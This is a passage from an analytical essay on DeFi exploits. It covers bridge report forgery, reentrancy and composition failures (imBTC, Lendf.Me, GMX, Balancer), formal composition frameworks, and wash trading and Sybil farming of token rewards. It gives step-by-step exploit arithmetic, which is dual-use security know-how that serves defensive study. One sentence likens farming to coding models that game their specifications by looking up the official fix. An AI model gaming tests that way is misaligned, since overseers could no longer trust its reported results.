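A mathematical proof that Kelp's contracts followed their specification would not have prevented the theft. Correct code guarantees that the escrow contract pays only if it has received a report with the required signatures, but depositors need it to pay only if somebody really burned the tokens on the other chain. Whether a signed report is true depends on people and servers, so nobody can establish it by studying the contract. At Ronin and Kelp, the reports had the required signatures, but nobody had burned the tokens. At Wormhole and Nomad, the contracts paid without a properly signed report, an error that a proof attempt could have revealed.

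Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification, accepts that the fault lay outside the contracts. Its *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) recommends including the verifier in the mathematical model and working out what happens if attackers control it. For Kelp, the model would have shown that one corrupted verifier could release everything in escrow. Anyone who knew that only one verifier was required could have worked this out without a model, but the audit did not cover that setting.

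The company also suggests automatic limits on payouts. If the contract had released at most 1% of the escrow per hour, the attackers would have received about $3 million in the first hour, and Kelp stopped them within about an hour. Such a limit reduces losses even when the report is false, but it also delays honest users who want to withdraw large amounts.

Light clients address the false report itself by having the contract check the signatures of the other chain's validators, so A now means that those validators approved a block containing the burn. Someone who controls a data server can withhold such a block but can't forge the signatures, so tampering with servers, as the Kelp attackers did, would not be enough.

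A light client needs more code than a contract that counts a few signatures, and that code can be wrong. BNB Chain's bridge used a light client, and in October 2022 an attacker exploited an error in the code that checked the tree of hashes. The attacker forged a proof that the bridge accepted and minted 2 million BNB, worth about $570 million. The validators halted the chain before most of the money could leave, but the attacker still took over $100 million. Formal verification is more useful for a light client than it would have been at Kelp, because more of what depositors rely on is in the code.

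Even a light client without errors depends on the other chain's validators or miners. In August 2020, attackers gathered enough computing power to replace thousands of recent blocks on Ethereum Classic, which reversed payments that the recipients had considered final. If a bridge's light client had correctly verified a deposit in one of those blocks and the bridge had minted tokens against it, the tokens would have stayed in circulation after the deposit disappeared.

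## Sound contracts that fail in combination

Kelp DAO's bridge failed because of a false report about another chain. A contract can also lose money because of another contract on the same chain, even when both work as designed.

Composability, the freedom to build on any contract without permission, makes such failures possible. One atomic transaction can run through contracts whose developers have never dealt with each other. Conventional finance could also make a series of operations atomic, but Qin, Zhou and colleagues expect in *CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021) that this would require slow and costly legal agreements. Negotiating those agreements would at least require each side to read the other's terms.

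Suppose contract A meets its specification as long as an external condition P holds, and somebody connects it to contract B, which meets its own specification but does not guarantee P. Depositors in A can then lose money even though neither contract has violated its specification. For example, Aave's loans to the Kelp attackers followed Aave's rules, but those rules depended on every rsETH being backed by ether.

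### A token that calls its owner

The token imBTC, issued by the company Tokenlon, represented bitcoin on Ethereum. It followed ERC-777, a standard that adds notifications to ordinary tokens. Before tokens leave an account, the token contract can call a program that the account's owner has chosen. In April 2020, attackers used these calls against the services Uniswap and Lendf.Me.

The first version of Uniswap paid a seller's ether before collecting the tokens. With an ordinary token this was harmless, because the seller could do nothing in between. With imBTC, the seller's program ran in between and could sell again while the pool's reserve of imBTC was still out of date. In a pool of 10 ETH and 10 imBTC, ignoring fees:

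| Event | ETH in pool | imBTC in pool |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 |
| A sale of 5 imBTC pays out 3.33 ETH | 6.67 | 10 |
| Another sale of 5, made before any imBTC arrives, pays out 2.22 ETH | 4.44 | 10 |
| All 10 imBTC arrive | 4.44 | 20 |
| The attacker buys back 10 imBTC for 4.44 ETH | 8.89 | 10 |

The attacker has the same amount of imBTC as before and 1.11 ETH of the depositors' money. Uniswap applies its formula correctly to the reserves it reads, but the product of the reserves, which should never fall, goes from 100 to 88.9. Bitdefender estimates Uniswap's loss at $300,000 to $1.1 million.

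Lendf.Me, a lender created by a company called dForce, lost more than $24 million. Quantstamp's *How the dForce hacker used reentrancy to steal 25 million* explains how. Suppose the attacker has already deposited 100 imBTC and now deposits 1 more:

1. Lendf.Me reads the attacker's recorded balance of 100, works out that the new balance will be 101, and sets that figure aside.
2. It asks the imBTC contract to collect the 1 imBTC. Before moving it, the imBTC contract calls the attacker's program.
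3. The program withdraws the original 100 imBTC. Lendf.Me pays and records a balance of 0.
4. The 1 imBTC arrives, and Lendf.Me records the figure it set aside, 101.

The attacker now has 100 imBTC and credit for 101. By repeating this, the attacker built up well over $25 million of recorded collateral and borrowed everything available in Lendf.Me's 12 markets. The attacker returned nearly all of the borrowed assets after a trading service gave the authorities in Singapore an IP address.

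Tokenlon said it knew of no security flaw in ERC-777 and that the token standard's combination with Uniswap's and Lendf.Me's contracts had enabled the attacks. SiliconANGLE (2020) reports that Tokenlon suspended imBTC after the Uniswap attack and resumed transfers that afternoon, once its partners said they were fine. The next morning, Lendf.Me reported that it too had been attacked. The Block's *Ethereum's ERC777 token standard faces scrutiny after $25M Open Finance exploits* (2020) reports that Lendf.Me's chief executive accepted the blame.

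Uniswap's flaw was already public. OpenZeppelin's *Exploiting Uniswap from reentrancy to actual profit* had demonstrated a working exploit for any Uniswap pool with an ERC-777 token, and credited ConsenSys Diligence with finding the flaw first. But anyone could open a Uniswap pool for any token, so warning developers could not keep imBTC out. Lendf.Me's managers could have refused imBTC, but they chose to accept it.

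### A value read halfway through an update

Developers who use a lock to protect a contract against reentrancy often leave the lock off functions that only report a value, since reading cannot change any balances. In a read-only reentrancy attack, the attacker interrupts the contract halfway through an update and gets another contract to read a value through one of these unlocked functions.

Suppose a pool holds 100 ETH and 100 units of another token, each worth 1 ETH, and has issued 200 shares. Each share is worth 1 ETH. An attacker has deposited 50 shares with a lender as collateral and now redeems 100 others. The pool cancels the 100 shares, sends 50 ETH, and then sends 50 units of the other token. The attacker's program runs when the ETH arrives, before the pool sends the other token. The pool then holds assets worth 150 ETH but has only 100 shares outstanding, so a lender that divides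 the pool's assets by its outstanding shares gets 1.5 ETH per share.

If the lender advances 75% of the collateral's apparent value, the attacker can borrow 56.25 ETH against shares worth 50 ETH. The pool then finishes the withdrawal, and its share price returns to 1. The lender bears the loss, while the pool's depositors lose nothing.

In February 2023 an attacker used this method to take about $3.6 million from dForce's newer lending markets, and later returned the money. The markets valued shares in a pool run by the exchange Curve at a price they read from the pool itself. A lending market can protect itself by first checking whether the pool is in the middle of an operation, if the pool's developers have provided a way to do so.

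### A transfer that delivers less than it states

Some tokens charge a fee on every transfer. If the fee is 1%, a transfer of 100 tokens delivers 99. A contract that receives those 99 tokens but records a deposit of 100 owes its depositors more than it holds.

In June 2020 an attacker used a token of this kind, STA, to take about $500,000 from pools at the exchange Balancer. The attacker used a flash loan to buy all but the smallest possible unit of a pool's STA, then sold one such unit back. The fee, rounded up, consumed that unit, so the pool recorded a unit it never received. This doubled the recorded STA reserve, and in a pool with two equally weighted tokens, doubling one reserve buys half of the other. The attacker then used a public function to reset the record to the pool's actual balance and sold another unit. In a two-token pool, ten such sales would leave less than a thousandth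 of the other token.

A contract can avoid this error by measuring its balance before and after a transfer and crediting the difference. But this fix is dangerous with a token like imBTC. Suppose a depositor sends 1 token, and their program deposits another 100 before the 1 arrives. The contract credits 100 for the second deposit. When the first deposit finishes, the balance has risen by 101, and the contract credits all of it, so the depositor has credit for 201 tokens after depositing 101. To prevent this, the contract also needs a lock that blocks new deposits until the current one finishes.

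### GMX

GMX let customers bet on prices with borrowed money. Its depositors owned shares, called GLP, in a pool of assets held by a contract called the Vault. On 9 July 2025 an attacker took about $42 million from the Vault, according to BlockSec's *#4 GMX Incident* (2026).

GMX's Vault accepted changes to customers' bets only while another GMX contract had switched trading on. GMX's normal routes to the Vault also updated a record of the average price at which customers had bet against each asset. One contract on these routes, OrderBook, paid some customers in ether while trading was still on, and its lock covered only OrderBook itself. When the attacker's program received such a payment, it called the Vault directly and opened a bet against bitcoin without updating the average. The attacker then closed the bet by a normal route, which did update the average, and the mismatch pushed it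 down. Five rounds lowered the average from about $108,000 to $1,900.

GMX used the average to calculate what customers who had bet against bitcoin owed the pool:

size of bets × (market price − average price) / average price.

When the average is near the market price of $108,000, each dollar bet adds almost nothing to the pool's apparent assets. With an average of $1,900, it adds about $56. Vora, Lei and colleagues (2026) report that the attacker opened a bet of $15 million, which by this formula adds more than $800 million. The price of GLP rose from $1.45 to $27, and the attacker redeemed GLP bought at the lower price for the pool's real assets. The attack took 15 transactions and just under 14 minutes. The attacker later returned all the money except a 10% bounty.

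The GMX exploit fits the definition of a composition failure only loosely. OrderBook's lock and the Vault's check both worked as written, and the loss came from what each didn't cover. But one team had written these contracts to work together and could have specified and tested them as a single program, whereas Lendf.Me's developers had no such control over imBTC.

### Measuring what a new contract adds

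*Clockwork Finance* defines safe composition without relying on a list of known mistakes. Its definition uses maximal extractable value (MEV), the most that someone who can choose and order transactions could gain from the current state of the chain. A new contract is composable if adding it raises the MEV by no more than a chosen fraction, ε. If the MEV is $100 before the contract is added and ε is 5%, the limit afterwards is $105.

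Few contracts that depend on each other pass this test. Even two copies of the same exchange fail when their prices differ, because a trader can buy from one and sell to the other. A contract that passes can later fail because the reserves in a pool have changed. Someone can also deploy a malicious contract, such as one that bribes block producers to put transactions in a particular order. *Clockwork Finance* concludes that a contract's security may be outside its developers' control.

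Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino (2026), in *A formal framework for the economic security of DeFi compositions*, object that the total an attacker can take is the wrong thing to measure. Suppose an attacker can take $1 from either an old contract or a new one, but not both. The total is $1 with or without the new contract, so the new contract passes the test even though an attacker can empty it. A contract that gives away tokens fails because it raises the total, even if it has nothing to do with any other contract.

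They propose measuring the new contracts' own losses. Let Δ be the new contracts and S the existing ones. Let L(Δ, D) be the largest loss an attacker can inflict on Δ by sending transactions only to contracts in the set D. The existing contracts do not interfere with the new ones if

L(Δ, S ∪ Δ) = L(Δ, Δ).

On the left, the attacker may call any contract, while on the right, the attacker may call only the new ones, although these can still call the old ones. If the two losses are equal, access to the rest of the chain does not let the attacker do more damage to Δ. The giveaway contract passes even though it is unsafe, because anyone can empty it without outside help. The test measures only the danger that comes from a contract's surroundings.

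One example is an option that costs 1 ETH and pays 10 ETH if a token's price reaches 2 ETH. The option reads the price from a constant-product pool of 600 ETH and 600 tokens, where the price starts at 1 ETH. An attacker buys the option and pays 300 ETH into the pool for 200 tokens, which leaves 900 ETH and 400 tokens and raises the price to 2.25 ETH. The attacker then collects 10 ETH from the option contract and sells the 200 tokens back for 300 ETH. Without access to the pool, the attacker could not have taken anything from the option contract, so L(Δ, S ∪ Δ) is 10 and L(Δ, Δ) is 0.

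An attacker with only 200 ETH could not have done this, because doubling the price takes about 249. Flash loans make that limit unreliable, so Bartoletti and colleagues also define a version in which the attacker has unlimited money. They prove that a new contract passes this version if any of the following holds:

- An attacker cannot inflict any loss on it, for instance because it never holds tokens between transactions.
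- It does not call any existing contract, directly or indirectly.
- Nothing an attacker does to existing contracts can change what it observes when it calls them, including the values they return, the tokens they send and whether the calls fail.

Applied to simplified versions of common services, the conditions give these results:

| New contract | What it relies on | Passes against unlimited money? |
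|---|---|---|
| Option | Price from a pool | No |
| Option | Price set by a trusted owner | Yes |
| Lender | Price from a pool | No |
| Lender | Price set by a trusted owner, and a fixed interest formula | Yes |
| Constant-product exchange | Nothing | Yes |
| Router that passes trades to other exchanges | Any exchanges | Yes, because it holds no tokens |

The contracts pass only if the owner is honest. The router also passes only in a narrow sense, because the definition counts losses to the contract but not to a customer who gets a bad price through it.

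Suppose an exchange sells a token too cheaply, but an attacker lacks the currency to buy it. If the attacker can get some of that currency from a second exchange, they can cause the first exchange a loss that they could not have caused otherwise. The second exchange makes no difference if the attacker is rich and already has the currency.

Bartoletti and colleagues partly answer the worry about contracts that strangers add. If the attacker has unlimited money and the contracts that a new contract depends on treat all callers alike, extra contracts deployed just before the new one cannot change whether it passes the security test. But two new contracts that pass separately can fail when deployed together. Designers face the same difficulty when they add up reward terms.

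The guarantee about extra contracts assumes that no contract calls one deployed after it, so it does not cover callbacks to an attacker's newly written program. The model also treats tokens as plain quantities with no code of their own, so it does not directly represent imBTC or STA, the unusual tokens used in the attacks on Lendf.Me and Balancer. It is much better suited to attacks that manipulate prices.

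### Whether "individually sound" means anything

A critic could argue that Lendf.Me was never sound, because its specification left out what a token might do during a transfer. Almost any program counts as correct if its specification leaves out enough. On this view, every apparent composition failure is due to an incomplete specification.

This is fair as a criticism of how people use the word "sound". Programmers who verify concurrent software have a long-standing answer to it, assume-guarantee reasoning. They write a specification in two parts, what a component requires of its surroundings and what it guarantees in return. To combine two components, they must show that each one's guarantees cover the other's requirements. The losses above come from requirements that nobody had matched to a guarantee:

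| Contract | What it required | What broke the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Lendf.Me | A transfer runs no outsider's code | imBTC called the sender's program |
| A lender that values pool shares | The pool is not in the middle of an update | The pool sent ether before the withdrawal was complete |
| A Balancer pool | A transfer delivers the stated amount | STA took a fee |
| GMX's Vault | Whoever opens a bet has updated the average price | OrderBook paid an outsider while trading was on |

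If two components rely on each other, the argument that both are correct can become circular. The usual solution is to prove that each one's guarantee holds for one more step, provided the other's has held so far. A whole function call can be too large a step, because the guarantees have to hold every time a contract passes control to another, as well as at the end of a function. Lendf.Me's records were correct after every ordinary deposit, but they were out of date when it called the token contract, and the attacker acted then.

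Writing requirements down also lets developers enforce some of them by using a lock, measuring the amount received, or accepting only tokens that somebody has checked. Without a written list, the person who approved imBTC for Lendf.Me had nothing to check it against. But developers can't list a requirement that nobody has thought of, and anyone can deploy a contract that guarantees nothing.

A guarantee can also disappear after deployment. Some contracts tried to block flash loans by requiring that the caller be the account that started the transaction. This check was reasonable when developers wrote it, because for years only a user account could meet the condition, and user accounts could not run code. In 2025 Ethereum and compatible chains began to let user accounts run code borrowed from a contract. That August, according to Vora and colleagues, an attacker used such an account to get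 past the check in a staking contract, which held users' tokens in return for rewards. The attacker inflated the token's price with a flash loan, deposited about 220,000 tokens at the higher value, and later withdrew 3.3 million. The theft was small, at $85,000.

### Tools that examine several contracts

*Clockwork Finance* also includes a tool that takes formal models of several contracts and searches for the order of transactions that extracts the most value. Ten transactions can run in more than 3.6 million orders, so the tool skips orders that must give the same result. With models of Maker, SushiSwap and two versions of Uniswap, it found an average of about $56 million a month in expected extractable value, without anyone having programmed an attack strategy. However, someone has to translate each contract into a model by hand and specify what kinds of transactions the attacker may add,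 and the tool's upper limits on losses hold only for those transactions.

*Penetrating the Hostile* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes DeFiTail, a tool that needs less preparation. It works from the contracts' compiled code, maps the paths through each contract, and joins the maps wherever one contract calls another. After discarding impossible paths, it uses a neural network trained on past attacks to recognize dangerous ones. Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.39% for access-control exploits and 97.43% for flash-loan exploits, which are 16.57 and 11.26 percentage points higher than competing tools achieved.

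These categories only partly overlap with composition failures. Li and colleagues' main example is the lender Euler, which lost $195 million in March 2023. The attack went through several contracts, but the cause was a missing check in Euler's own code.

A highly accurate tool can also raise many false alarms, because few contracts are exploitable. Suppose 100 contracts out of 10,000 are vulnerable, and a tool correctly classifies 97.43% of both the vulnerable and the safe ones. It would find about 97 of the vulnerable contracts and raise about 254 false alarms, so more than 70% of its warnings would be wrong. Wu and colleagues' comparison of detectors showed that tools can also do much worse on attacks their designers did not choose.

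## Farming token reward programs

A new exchange or lender is of little use until other people use it, so many DeFi projects pay early users in the project's own tokens. The projects want people who will still be trading or lending there in a few years, but no contract can measure that today. These token reward programs therefore pay for what can be measured now, such as trading volume, deposits or the number of active accounts.

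Farming means doing the activity a program counts just to collect the reward. It doesn't require a bug, because the contract counts the activity correctly and pays what its designers promised. The rule itself is bad, as The DAO's voting rules were. Counts of exploit losses leave farming out because no deposits go missing, but honest users get a smaller share of the reward, and token holders lose value when farmers sell. Of all the ways people have exploited smart contracts, farming is the closest to specification gaming, such as coding models looking up the official fix.

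### What a wash trader earns

Wash trading means trading with oneself to inflate measured volume. Suppose an exchange gives out tokens worth $100,000 a day in proportion to each trader's volume. Honest customers trade $10 million a day, and the fee is 0.3%. At first, a dollar of fake volume earns almost one cent in tokens and costs 0.3 cents in fees, but the return falls as fake volume grows, because the same $100,000 is split across more trading.

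Let R be the daily reward, H the honest volume, c the cost of trading one dollar, and w the volume that a single wash trader adds. The profit is

R · w / (H + w) − c · w,

which is highest when H + w = √(R · H / c). With the numbers above, the best total is $18.26 million, so the wash trader adds about $8.3 million. They collect $45,200 in tokens, pay $24,800 in fees and keep about $20,500.

Other people can do the same. If each wash trader chooses the best amount given what the others are doing, the results are:

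| Wash traders | Total daily volume | Fake share | Daily profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $18.3 million | 45% | $20,500 |
| 2 | $23.7 million | 58% | $8,400 |
| 10 | $31.1 million | 68% | $460 |
| No limit | $33.3 million | 70% | 0 |

With free entry, volume grows until each dollar of it earns only what it costs, which happens when total volume reaches R / c. Wash trading is profitable as long as R is greater than c · H, meaning the program gives out more than honest customers would spend on their trades. Here the program gives out $100,000 and honest customers spend $30,000.

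At a volume of $33.3 million, the exchange collects $100,000 a day in fees and gives out the same amount in tokens. It has in effect sold its tokens at the market price, and it can advertise more than three times its real volume. Honest traders receive $30,000 in tokens, just enough to cover their fees.

The cost c can be much lower than the advertised fee, because on an automated market maker the fee usually goes to the pool's depositors. A wash trader who owns 90% of the pool gets 90% of the fee back. With a 0.3% fee, c is then 0.03%, and the trader can trade up to $333 million before the cost exceeds the reward.

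### Exchanges that paid for trading

FCoin, a conventional exchange that opened in May 2018, reimbursed its customers' trading fees in its own token, FT. A competitor, BitForex, reimbursed 120% of fees. That makes c negative, so the formula puts no limit on volume. Hacken, a security company, reported that volume in BitForex's main bitcoin market rose from 35,000 bitcoins to over a million.

In practice, the token's price limits farming, because farmers sell what they earn. The exchange FCoin paid holders of its token, FT, a share of trading fees to encourage them to keep it. *The Death of FCoin* (hhe) reports that FT rose to about $1.26 within two weeks and later fell to $0.08, and that trading volume fell with it. In February 2020, FCoin stopped withdrawals because it was short of 7,000 to 13,000 bitcoins, worth up to $130 million, according to *Trans-Fee Mining Bubble Finally Popped as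 FCoin Goes Bankrupt* (Abdel-Qader, 2020). Rewards paid in FT would not by themselves explain that shortage.

The marketplace LooksRare used the same rule as the example above, dividing a daily supply of its LOOKS token in proportion to trading volume. It dealt in non-fungible tokens (NFTs), which each represent a specific item, such as a digital picture. An NFT has no standard price, so an owner with two accounts can sell it to themselves for any amount they can finance. LooksRare opened on 10 January 2022, and wash trading across the NFT market peaked the next day, according to *The Dark Side of NFTs* (2023).

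In *A Game of NFTs*, La Morgia, Mei and colleagues (2022) looked for groups of accounts that passed an NFT around and also got their money from the same source, sent their proceeds to one place, or ended with no net gain or loss before gas. By 18 January, such groups accounted for 84.79% of LooksRare's volume, or $3.3 billion. On OpenSea, a larger marketplace without a reward program, they accounted for 0.49% of volume.

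In one case, two accounts sold an NFT back and forth eight times in less than an hour, for a total of 5,734 ETH. They paid LooksRare a 2% fee, about 115 ETH, and received LOOKS worth $1.49 million, about 7.7% of the volume, for a profit of $1.1 million. At that rate, total volume could have almost quadrupled before wash trading became unprofitable.

La Morgia and colleagues calculated the profit or loss of 457 operations that claimed rewards, valuing the tokens on the day of the claim. About 80% made a profit. Gains totaled roughly $400 million and losses about $310,000. Some wash traders instead tried to make an NFT look sought-after and sell it to a stranger, who had to be persuaded to pay, whereas the reward program pays automatically. After fees, about half of those who found a buyer lost money.

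*Non-fungible token transactions* (2022) reports that many people kept wash trading even after LooksRare raised its fees and limited the tokens it gave out each day. *Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* (2024) says that its competitor X2Y2 also rewarded volume and charged a fee of only 0.5%. With free entry, the same reward supports four times as much volume at a 0.5% fee as at a 2% fee.

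### One person with thousands of accounts

An airdrop distributes tokens to accounts that have used a service. Projects often set a minimum and a maximum per account so that the tokens reach many people. These limits give people a reason to open Sybil accounts, which are accounts that one party runs while posing as many users.

Arbitrum's airdrop in March 2023 gave accounts points for activity such as making transactions in several months. Accounts with at least three points received between 625 and 10,250 tokens. A user with seventeen accounts at the minimum therefore received 10,625 tokens, more than a user with one account at the maximum. A purely proportional reward would have removed the incentive to split activity across accounts, but it would have favored the largest users and made wash trading worthwhile again.

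An extra account is worth opening if

(1 − p) · v > k,

where p is the chance that the project detects it, v is the value of its tokens, and k is the cost of qualifying. The cost is often small because accounts can share money. The bridge Hop, for example, required at least two transfers worth $1,000 in total. A farmer could send the same $1,000 through one account after another and pay only the fees.

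*Toward Resilient Airdrop Mechanisms* (Luo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined 150 groups of accounts that people had reported to Hop as Sybils. In about half the groups, more than half the accounts had passed on nearly the same amount within 30 minutes of receiving it. In 83 groups, a single account had funded over 80% of the others.

Projects look for the same signs. Arbitrum's developer, Offchain Labs, mapped transfers between accounts and searched for closely connected clusters, and people then checked the results for mistakes. Nansen, a blockchain analytics firm that helped design the airdrop, reports that this process excluded about 135,000 Sybil accounts and left 625,143 eligible. Nansen acknowledges that a genuine user and a farmer can leave identical records because they differ only in purpose.

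The search probably missed more accounts than it caught. According to crypto.news' *Arbitrum airdrop marred by Sybil attacks*, the research firm X-explore found another 148,595 Sybil accounts that were due to receive 21.8% of the airdrop. The rules had let through clusters of fewer than 20 accounts, among others. X-explore's count is also an estimate, because the firm could not verify its labels.

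A stricter search excludes more real users. Linea, another chain built on Ethereum, had Nansen check 1,297,203 accounts. Polk reports in *Linea Airdrop Sybil Detection* that the first pass flagged 50.45% of them. Many people have several accounts for ordinary reasons, so Nansen relaxed its thresholds and removed 39.85% instead. It mostly targeted groups of around 20 or more accounts and tolerated smaller farmers. A farmer who knows this can run several unconnected groups of 15.

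Published accuracy figures depend on who labeled the examples. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports precision and recall above 90% for a classifier trained on 193,701 accounts, 23,240 of them labeled as Sybils. At exactly 90%, the classifier would miss about 2,300 Sybils and wrongly flag about 2,300 other users. The labels came from the exchange Binance, which had taken back rewards from suspects and counted them as Sybils if they lost an appeal or never filed one. An honest user who didn't bother to appeal would be labeled a Sybil, and the classifier would be scored as correct for flagging that user.

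Farmers have also become harder to recognize. In two-thirds of the Hop groups, most accounts had made almost the same number of transfers. In Luo and colleagues' later data from LayerZero, the messaging system that Kelp DAO used, accounts averaged 129 transactions each, and the amounts varied widely. Both datasets include only farmers who were caught, so the most careful ones are missing. On the chain zkSync Era, one suspected network of 21,877 accounts traded a token among themselves on a private exchange, The Defiant reports. The network's operator had apparently built the exchange just to generate activity.

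### Deposits that leave

Lenders and exchanges also reward deposits, a practice called liquidity mining. It spread in 2020, when the exchange SushiSwap used it to attract deposits from Uniswap. Nansen studied about 40,000 entries and exits at 28 copies of SushiSwap's reward contract and found that 42% of the people who deposited on a contract's first day left within 24 hours, and 70% had left by the third day. DeFi users call deposits that leave this quickly mercenary liquidity. The rewards were highest at the start and shrank as more people joined, so it made sense to leave early for the next program.

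Some of the deposits these programs attracted were not available to other borrowers. When a lender rewards both deposits and loans, a farmer can deposit a token, borrow most of it back and deposit it again. If users can borrow up to 80% of what they deposit, repeating this turns $1,000 into $5,000 of deposits and $4,000 of debt. Suppose depositors earn 2% interest, borrowers pay 4%, and the program pays each of them 3% in rewards. The farmer earns 5% on $5,000, which is $250, and pays a net 1% on $4,000, which is $40. The remaining $210 is a 21% return on the original $1,000, while an ordinary depositor earns 5%. The lender can advertise $5,000 of deposits, but other borrowers can use only $1,000.

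Park and Stinner (2024), in *Phantom Liquidity in Decentralized Lending*, measured this at Aave and its competitor Compound from their launches to early 2023. Accounts that used the strategy supplied an average of 18% of deposits and took 31% of loans, with peaks above 80%. When Aave started its program in April 2021, these accounts' deposits rose from $39 million to $1.22 billion in ten days. When Aave cut rewards, the accounts immediately withdrew 18% of their deposits. Automated services that move deposits to wherever returns are highest controlled much of this money.

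### Farming for rewards that nobody has announced

People also farm when they only expect a reward. Polymarket users bet on future events by trading contracts that pay a fixed amount if a given event happens. Until at least October 2025, the platform charged no trading fees and did not check identities, and many users hoped it would issue a token. With the cost c close to zero, even a small chance of an airdrop could make wash trading worthwhile.

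*Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) classified nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume through October 2025 as likely wash trading. The share peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose to about 20% by early October. Sirolly told Fortune (2025) that peaks in real trading followed the news, while peaks in wash trading were more likely to follow rumors about a token. Polymarket confirmed in October 2025 that it would hold an airdrop.

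The method gives each account a starting score for how consistently it closes its positions, then repeatedly averages that score with the scores of the accounts it trades with. Wash traders close their positions and trade mostly with each other, so their scores stay near 1. Professional market makers also close their positions, but they trade with people who keep theirs, which lowers the market makers' scores. Sirolly and colleagues say no definitive record exists to check the results against, but they found that suspected clusters usually lost money because outsiders sometimes intercepted their trades, which fits with people paying for a chance at a later reward.

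Estimates for 2026 vary with the method. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) applies the same scoring to a selection of Polymarket markets and flags 13.8% of the shares traded. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) counts only trades between an account and itself, or between two accounts that quickly swap sides, and finds a median of 0.97% across 600 markets. This median is a lower limit, and a farmer with three accounts could avoid the test.

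Exchanges for perpetual futures have used airdrops to compete for traders. In September 2025, after redesigning its airdrop campaign, Aster overtook the market leader, Hyperliquid, in daily volume. The data service DefiLlama removed Aster's figures in early October because they closely tracked volumes at Binance, according to The Block's *Aster's token drops 10% after DefiLlama head raises wash trading concerns* (2025). DefiLlama's head said he had no evidence that the volume was entirely fake. DL News' *Aster’s $100bn perp volume was ‘suspicious’. But was it fake?* explains that nobody could check because Aster did not provide the software outsiders would need to examine individual trades. (DL News and DefiLlama are sister companies.) Traders' individual records make it possible to detect fake volume, but an exchange that rewards volume has little reason to publish them.

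### What projects have tried

The most reliable defense against wash trading is to pay out less than the trader spends. In the example above, wash trading would be unprofitable at any daily reward below $30,000, provided the trader cannot recover fees in some other way. But a reward that small is only a discount, which the exchange could have given by lowering its fees.

Identity checks make Sybil accounts more expensive but don't prevent them. Binance classified 12% of its labeled accounts as Sybils, even though they came from a program for customers whose identities it had verified. Linea's users had also passed a check meant to prove they were human, but Nansen still removed about two-fifths of them. Farmers can pay other people to pass a check or buy accounts that already have. The checks may still have kept out many more Sybils, but neither program shows what would have happened without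 them.

A lockup delays withdrawals or the payment of tokens, so people can't leave on the first day. It deters farmers whose money could earn more elsewhere. Other farmers may still leave on the day the lockup ends, and until then the project can't tell them from loyal users. A farmer who worries that the token will lose value during the lockup can offset the risk by betting against the token with perpetual futures, if an exchange offers them.

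Projects also keep their criteria secret, or choose them after the activity, so that farmers don't know exactly what to aim for. Farmers respond by guessing from earlier airdrops and doing a little of everything. Transfers among the reported Hop accounts jumped in December 2021 and January 2022, when the press was reporting airdrop rumors. Secrecy makes farming more expensive, but it also keeps honest users from knowing what will count and makes inside information valuable.

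LayerZero combined several of these methods in 2024. It recorded past activity on 1 May without disclosing the criteria, The Defiant reports. Mitch (2024) then announced in *Addressing Sybil Activity* that farmers who confessed within 14 days would keep 15% of their tokens. Farmers LayerZero caught later would get nothing, and whoever reported them could collect 10%. Confessing makes sense only for a farmer who thinks the chance of being caught is above 85%. By 13 May, owners had reported about 100,000 of their own accounts, according to ForkLog.

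LayerZero's first search flagged over 2 million accounts, but it cut the list to 803,093 to avoid accusing real users, crypto.news reports. People then farmed the reward for informers as well. LayerZero received so many reports that it paused the reporting program, and its chief executive suggested requiring a deposit of about 0.02 ETH with each report, according to ForkLog.

Of about 6 million accounts, 1.28 million qualified. Claimants also had to donate 10 cents per token to a fund for Ethereum's developers. The token started trading at about $4, so the donation took about 2.5% of the tokens' value from farmers and real users alike and did not help tell them apart.

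### Farming as a marketing cost

Defenders of reward programs argue that projects know about farming and tolerate it because the programs attract attention. Luo and colleagues summarize an argument by Yaish and others that platforms can use farmers to strengthen network effects, the tendency of a service to become more useful as more people join. Even a farmer's deposit gives other traders better prices while it stays on the platform.

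*Airdrop Games* (2025) models airdrops formally. If a service needs a minimum number of users to be worth anything, it can settle into either of two stable outcomes, one with enough users and one with none. An airdrop may help it attract enough users, but the outcome with none remains stable however many tokens the project offers, because the tokens are worthless if nobody joins.

Park and Stinner estimated how farming affected other users of Aave and Compound. The farmers' extra deposits lowered interest rates, which saved borrowers $649 million and cost other depositors $602 million. The net benefit was $47 million, or about 7% of what the programs paid out. This supports the claim that farming can help other users, but the benefit was a poor return on the rewards. The estimate covers only interest payments, so it excludes any benefit from customers who came because the platforms looked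 busy.

The argument also requires some of the new users to stay. *Airdrops* (Messias, Yaish and Livshits, 2023) followed nine airdrops and found that recipients sold between 14% and 66% of the tokens in their first transfer. Recipients can sell their tokens and still use the service, so the paper also examined activity on Arbitrum. The number of active accounts stayed 50% above its level before the airdrop, but the average account made less than 75% as many transactions as before. Optimism and zkSync Era, two competing chains, grew as much or more over the same months without holding an airdrop.

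This comparison is weaker evidence against airdrops than it looks, because it may be between a chain that had already paid and one that people expected to pay. zkSync Era had not yet held an airdrop, and Messias and colleagues note that people also use a chain because they expect a future one. Some of zkSync Era's growth was probably farming, as the network of 21,877 accounts suggests.

LayerZero's traffic is similarly hard to interpret. It fell from 348,000 messages a day just before the record date to 31,000 on 17 June, then returned to about 300,000 around the token's launch, according to The Block's *LayerZero's ZRO token faces mixed reactions as sybil crackdown continues* (2024). The recovery could mean that real users came back, but farmers also had a reason to return because LayerZero had said it would distribute more tokens over the next three years.

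Hyperliquid is the best example for defenders of token rewards. It rewarded early traders with a large airdrop in November 2024, and in July 2026 it still handled an average of $6.6 billion a day, 36.8% of all trading on decentralized exchanges for perpetual futures, according to *Public Trader Identity* (2026). Its trades are public, so outsiders can look for wash trading. But traders may have stayed because they liked the exchange, so its success doesn't show how much the airdrop contributed. A project could measure the effect of rewards by offering them to a random selection of new users, then comparing how many users with and without rewards were still paying fees a year after the rewards ended. Sybil accounts would complicate this test, because a farmer with enough accounts would have some in both groups.

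## What the loss statistics show

Security firms leave farming out of their loss figures, but they include many thefts that had nothing to do with a contract's rules. Someone with a stolen private key, for example, can empty an account regardless of the code. Only a breakdown of the totals by cause can show how much people have taken by gaming coded rules.

### Counting losses

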